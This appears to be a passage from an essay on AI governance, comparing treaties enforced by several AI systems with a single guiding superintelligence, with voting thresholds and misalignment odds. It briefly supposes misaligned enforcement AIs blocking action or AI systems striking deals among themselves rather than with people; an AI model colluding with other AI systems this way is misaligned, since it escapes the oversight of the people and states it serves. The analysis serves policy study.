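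The comparison favours an agreement among many when some of the AI systems are misaligned, because nothing could stop a single system with the wrong goals. An agreement could rely on five enforcement systems, each built by a different group of countries, and act only when at least four concur. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that four or more were misaligned would be about 3 in 100,000. The drawback is that two misaligned systems could block necessary action, and the chance of having at least two is about 2 per cent. These figures no longer hold if all five developers copy one another's training methods, or if the AI systems find it easier to make deals among themselves than with people. A Gardener's designers could also build it from five parts that check one another, but one group would still have designed them all.

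States can amend or leave an agreement, which makes it easier to correct mistakes but also to break promises. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. An expiry date would force members to reconsider the rules regularly, but a state that planned to cheat could wait for the agreement to expire. A guiding superintelligence would keep its rules for as long as it existed, and people who later regretted them would be unable to escape unless its founders had provided a way that the superintelligence could not block.

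AI-assisted agreement is easier to begin today than a single guiding superintelligence, or Gardener. Krier proposes starting with office thermostats, shared flats and household chores, then moving on to parking and city planning as people learn to trust their AI delegates, and perhaps one day to disputes between states. The last step is by far the largest. Courts can enforce the earlier deals, so successful parking agreements would be little evidence of whether China would honour a treaty. Governments would probably have to work on verification and commitment directly, starting with small deals on arms control or incident reporting. Nobody knows how to build an aligned Gardener, and an open attempt would start the race that its supporters most fear. But an attempt would not need the consent of anyone outside the project, so a group that had given up on agreement might try it anyway.

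### Where the two meet

The two options become more alike as their weaknesses are fixed. An agreement that could stop a lone attacker anywhere and hold every state to its terms would need inspectors in every country, control over critical supplies such as AI chips, and enough force to act against a member that refused to comply. It would also have to stop anyone from building a rival power. This would satisfy much of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, although a body that governed only one or two dangerous technologies would have no say over taxes or territory. Even under an agreement, officials might abuse their power and rules might outlive their usefulness.

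A guiding superintelligence could also come to resemble an agreement. If people elected the bodies that set its goals, and it only prevented mass killing and enforced treaties, it would be Krier's framework guarantor for the whole world, with the delegates bargaining freely under it. A singleton that controlled only the most dangerous technologies would leave most of life outside its control, so people would not have to choose between tyranny and destructive competition, as Alexander wrote as though they did.

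A treaty-enforcing AI that rivals built together would also be a singleton in at least one domain, since it would have to be stronger than any of them. They would have to complete all four steps of coordination to build it, and monitor one another's computers throughout the work. AI-assisted agreement may therefore lead to a guiding superintelligence that nobody imposes on anyone else, and a verified pause like the one in *Plan A*, which Alexander himself helped write, could give the rivals time to design it.

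Bostrom notes that a singleton created before anyone has a decisive lead could share its benefits more fairly than one that emerges from a winner's victory. The nearest Chinese company is only months behind the leading American ones, so both governments still have a reason to bargain. If the outcome became certain, the winning side would have much less reason to bargain, and the losing side might be too frightened to wait.
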